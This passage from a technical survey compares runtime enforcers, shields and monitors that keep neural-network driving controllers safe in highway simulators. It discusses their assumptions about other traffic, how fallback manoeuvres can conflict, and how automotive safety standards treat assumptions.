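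After eight hours, the tool showed that the car keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of runs, with 99.8 per cent confidence. Testing the whole system without contracts gave 91.55 per cent, and the contract method exceeded that figure within 15 minutes. For a drone that flies along a wall, the contract method gave 99.81 per cent, compared with 99.61 per cent for testing the whole system.

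A limit of 94.59 per cent still allows the car to come too close in about one run out of 18. More testing could not have raised the limit above 99 per cent, because Vin and colleagues assumed that the brakes deliver the required deceleration with a probability of 99 per cent. The results also hold only for the simulator. In the car example, the camera component is simulated by adding random noise to the true distance, so the experiment does not show how the method performs with the errors of a real network.

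### Correcting commands while the car drives

Bombarda, Bonfanti and colleagues added an enforcer to the ABZ networks in *Safety enforcement for autonomous driving on a simulated highway using Asmeta models@run.time*. The enforcer is a small rule-based model, written with the Asmeta toolset, that runs alongside the simulation. At each decision, it receives the positions and speeds of the cars and the network's chosen action, and it may replace that action. The main rule brakes if the gap is no larger than the distance that responsibility-sensitive safety prescribes. Other rules speed the car up when the gap is much larger and move it into the lane to the right when that lane is free.

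The safe distance, which assumes that the car accelerates during its whole reaction time, is 115 metres in the example above. The enforcer would therefore brake at a gap of 100 metres, where the envelope of Prebet and colleagues allows the car to hold its speed.

A model checker proved that the enforcer follows its rules, for example that its next command is "slower" whenever the gap is too small. The model contains no equations of motion, so the checker did not prove that "slower" prevents a crash. Bombarda and colleagues tested this in simulated runs of up to 100 seconds. Without the enforcer, the networks crashed in 210 of 400 runs, mostly because half of the runs used an adversarial network that its trainers had rewarded for crashing. With the enforcer, one of 800 runs ended in a crash. In that run, the simulator reported only the four nearest cars ahead and did not include the car directly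 in front until it was too late. Bombarda and colleagues saw no such crash when the car made two decisions per second instead of one.

The enforcer's computing time on a laptop averaged at most 6.07 seconds per run of about 200 decisions, or roughly 30 milliseconds per decision. This includes the web requests between the enforcer and the program that executes the rules. The delay hardly matters for a network that decides every half second, but Autoware's controllers issue commands every 30 milliseconds, so such a check would take up their whole cycle.

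The strictest version of the rule always assumed top speed and a stationary car ahead. Under it, one network covered only 80 metres in 100 seconds, compared with almost a kilometre on its own. The enforcer braked until the car ahead was out of sight, then switched off because it acts only when it can measure a car ahead. The network then slowed to a stop on the empty road. The enforcer followed its rules throughout, but the car made little progress. Adding the rule that speeds the car up raised the distance to 1.44 kilometres.

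*Simulation and Code Generation for Validation and Verification of Formal B Models* (Vu, 2025) uses a shield for the same simulator with three lanes. Before each decision, a formal model works out which actions are safe, and the network chooses among them. Vu compares a shield that uses fixed distances, such as 40 metres for accelerating, with one that uses the formula from responsibility-sensitive safety. The table gives the share of 1,000 one-minute runs without a crash.

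| Network | No shield | Fixed distances | Calculated distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 93.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Higher penalty for crashes | 98.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
| Adversarial (rewarded for crashes) | 0.5% | 23.9% | 98.7% |

The shields look equally good with the two ordinary networks, but the adversarial network exposes the weakness of fixed distances, so it is the better test of a shield. Most of the remaining crashes happened at top speed, where the car needed more distance to brake than its sensors covered. A shield could prevent these by keeping the speed low enough for the car to stop within its sensor range, as the free spaces of Bozga and Sifakis do.

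Programs can also compute shields automatically, but state explosion then returns. *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes shields that keep a distance of 20 metres in a highway simulator. With two lanes and a fixed speed, the shield had 358 entries and took 0.1 seconds to compute. With three lanes and a variable speed, it had 232,216 entries and took 50 seconds.

### What each solution assumes about other cars

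The three studies of the ABZ simulator all report few or no crashes, but they rely on different assumptions about the traffic.

| | Prebet and colleagues | Vu | Bombarda and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanes | One | Three | One or three |
| Proved by a tool | No collision, for a drive of any length | No complete proof | The enforcer's commands follow its rules |
| Cars ahead | Brake no harder than a known limit | Brake no harder than a known limit | Brake no harder than a known limit and are among the four nearest, within 200 metres |
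| Cars behind | Accelerate no harder than a known limit | Matter only for lane changes | Not considered |
| Crashes with the safeguard | 0 of 1,000, behind a braking car | 13 of 1,000, with the adversarial network | 1 of 800 |

The crash rates are not comparable because the networks, traffic and starting positions differ. Prebet and colleagues started every run in a state from which the car could still stop in time. When they verified their second network with up to five cars, they assumed that each additional car ahead drives faster than the one behind it. That assumption excludes the end of a traffic jam, where the cars furthest ahead are the slowest.

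Bombarda and colleagues count the right-hand lane as free if it has no traffic ahead of the self-driving car. Their simulator does not report cars behind, so the enforcer could move the car into the path of a faster one. Their tests did not expose this, perhaps because the networks usually drove faster than the traffic.

### Detecting a failed assumption

Some assumptions are easy to monitor. A clock shows whether the controller still runs every T seconds, and a rain sensor shows whether the laser's accuracy guarantee applies. Assumptions about braking are harder to monitor. The system can measure how hard the car ahead can brake only when that car brakes, and it may detect how weak its own brakes are only in an emergency.

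ModelPlex can also produce a monitor for the surroundings, which compares each change in the cars' positions and speeds with what the model allows. In the method that Prebet and colleagues use for shielding, the safety check applies only while the surroundings match the model. They found that the simulator deviated from the model so often that this condition would have switched the shield off in most situations. They therefore reduced the condition to checking that the car can still avoid a crash from its current state. They also had to widen the permitted range of speeds, because the simulator sometimes produced speeds slightly outside it. Switching a safeguard off when an assumption fails leaves the network in sole control in an unusual situation.

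Suppose a car at 30 metres per second follows one at 20 with a gap of 55 metres. The proof assumes both cars can brake at 5 metres per second squared, so it requires a gap of 50 metres. But the road is wet, and the following car can brake at only 3. The car ahead has better tyres and can still brake at 5. The required gap is now 900/6 − 400/10 = 110 metres.

The theorem holds for every value of the braking limit, so the monitor can replace 5 with 3 and keep using the same formulas. But the theorem also requires a sufficient starting gap, and the car has only half of that gap. If it brakes at 3 and the car ahead holds its speed, the proof applies again after 2.75 seconds. If the car ahead makes an emergency stop at the start of that period, the cars collide at about 18 metres per second. The monitor therefore has to detect the wet road early enough for the car to slow down before it needs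 its full braking power.

Researchers can estimate in advance how far off an assumption may be. In *On The Road Again (Safely)*, Betancourt and Castiglioni (2025) used a tool called STARK to model a highway where one car has a controller and the others form an unpredictable environment. They used simulations and a special logic to analyse how robust the controlled car's safety is when conditions deviate from the model.

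A stricter assumption is not always the solution. If a car in a car park had to allow for every movement a pedestrian might make, it could hardly move. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) describes a shield for automated valet parking that estimates the probability of hitting a pedestrian and overrides the network only when this probability exceeds a threshold. The car's safety then depends on how accurate these estimates are.

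### The fallback manoeuvre interacts too

When a monitor detects a problem, the car has to brake, stop at the roadside, return control to the driver or take some other fallback action. The fallback is another component with its own assumptions, and it shares the brakes and steering with the others. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco was pulling over to the kerb, as its designers had intended it to do after a collision.

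In the small model of Prebet and colleagues, the fallback brakes if the controlled car is behind the other car. If the controlled car is ahead, the fallback accelerates, because the car behind may speed up without regard for it. They proved the two cases as separate theorems, each with only one other car. On a real road, a car often has one in front and one behind, which neither theorem covers.

Suppose all acceleration and braking is limited to 5 metres per second squared, the top speed is 40 metres per second, and the controlled car decides once per second. It is travelling at 30 metres per second, with one car 55 metres ahead travelling at 20 and another 15 metres behind travelling at 30. Under the theorem for the car ahead, the controlled car may only brake, because holding its speed would require a gap of 80 metres. Under the theorem for the car behind, it may hold its speed, which requires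 a gap of 10 metres, but may not brake, which requires 25. No action satisfies both theorems, so two monitors, each with a correct proof, would send the car conflicting commands.

An engineer could resolve the conflict by assuming that the driver behind will brake too, as responsibility-sensitive safety does. The car is then always allowed to brake for the car ahead, and a rear-end collision counts as the rear driver's fault. Vu notes that no action can guarantee the safety distance when other cars surround the controlled car.

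A fallback may also be weaker than the proof assumes. In the first version of Vu's simulation, the "slower" command could not bring the car below 20 metres per second, so when the shield correctly left only this command available, the car ran into slower traffic. Vu and colleagues also found a rare crash in which the controlled car and another car, on opposite outer lanes, moved into the middle lane at the same moment. Both saw an empty lane, as in Bochmann and colleagues' example of two simultaneous reservations.

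Returning control to the driver also assumes that the driver is alert and has enough time to take over. In the 300-metre bend, the lane-centring controller would leave the driver about half a second.

### What safety standards ask about assumptions

Suppliers often develop a component before they know which cars will use it. ISO 26262, the main standard on faults in the electronics of road vehicles, calls such a component a safety element out of context. The supplier has to write down the requirements and surroundings it assumes, and the car maker has to confirm them when it installs the component. If an assumption does not hold, someone has to change the component or the car, or show that the difference is harmless. This is a compatibility check between contracts, but people do it on documents written in ordinary language.

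ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a fault, such as low sun dazzling a camera. It calls for developers to look for the conditions that trigger such hazards, both before and after the cars are on the road. ISO/PAS 8800, a specification from December 2024, adds guidance on AI components. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, calls for a safety case, which is a structured argument with evidence for each claim, and for indicators that show during operation whether the claims still hold. None of these documents requires a formal proof.

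Formal contracts could supply much of what these standards require. The steering contract limits speed in bends to v²/R ≤ 3, and the number of times cars enter a bend above that limit could also serve as an indicator after the sale. This count would miss a car that slides out of a snowy bend while within the limit.
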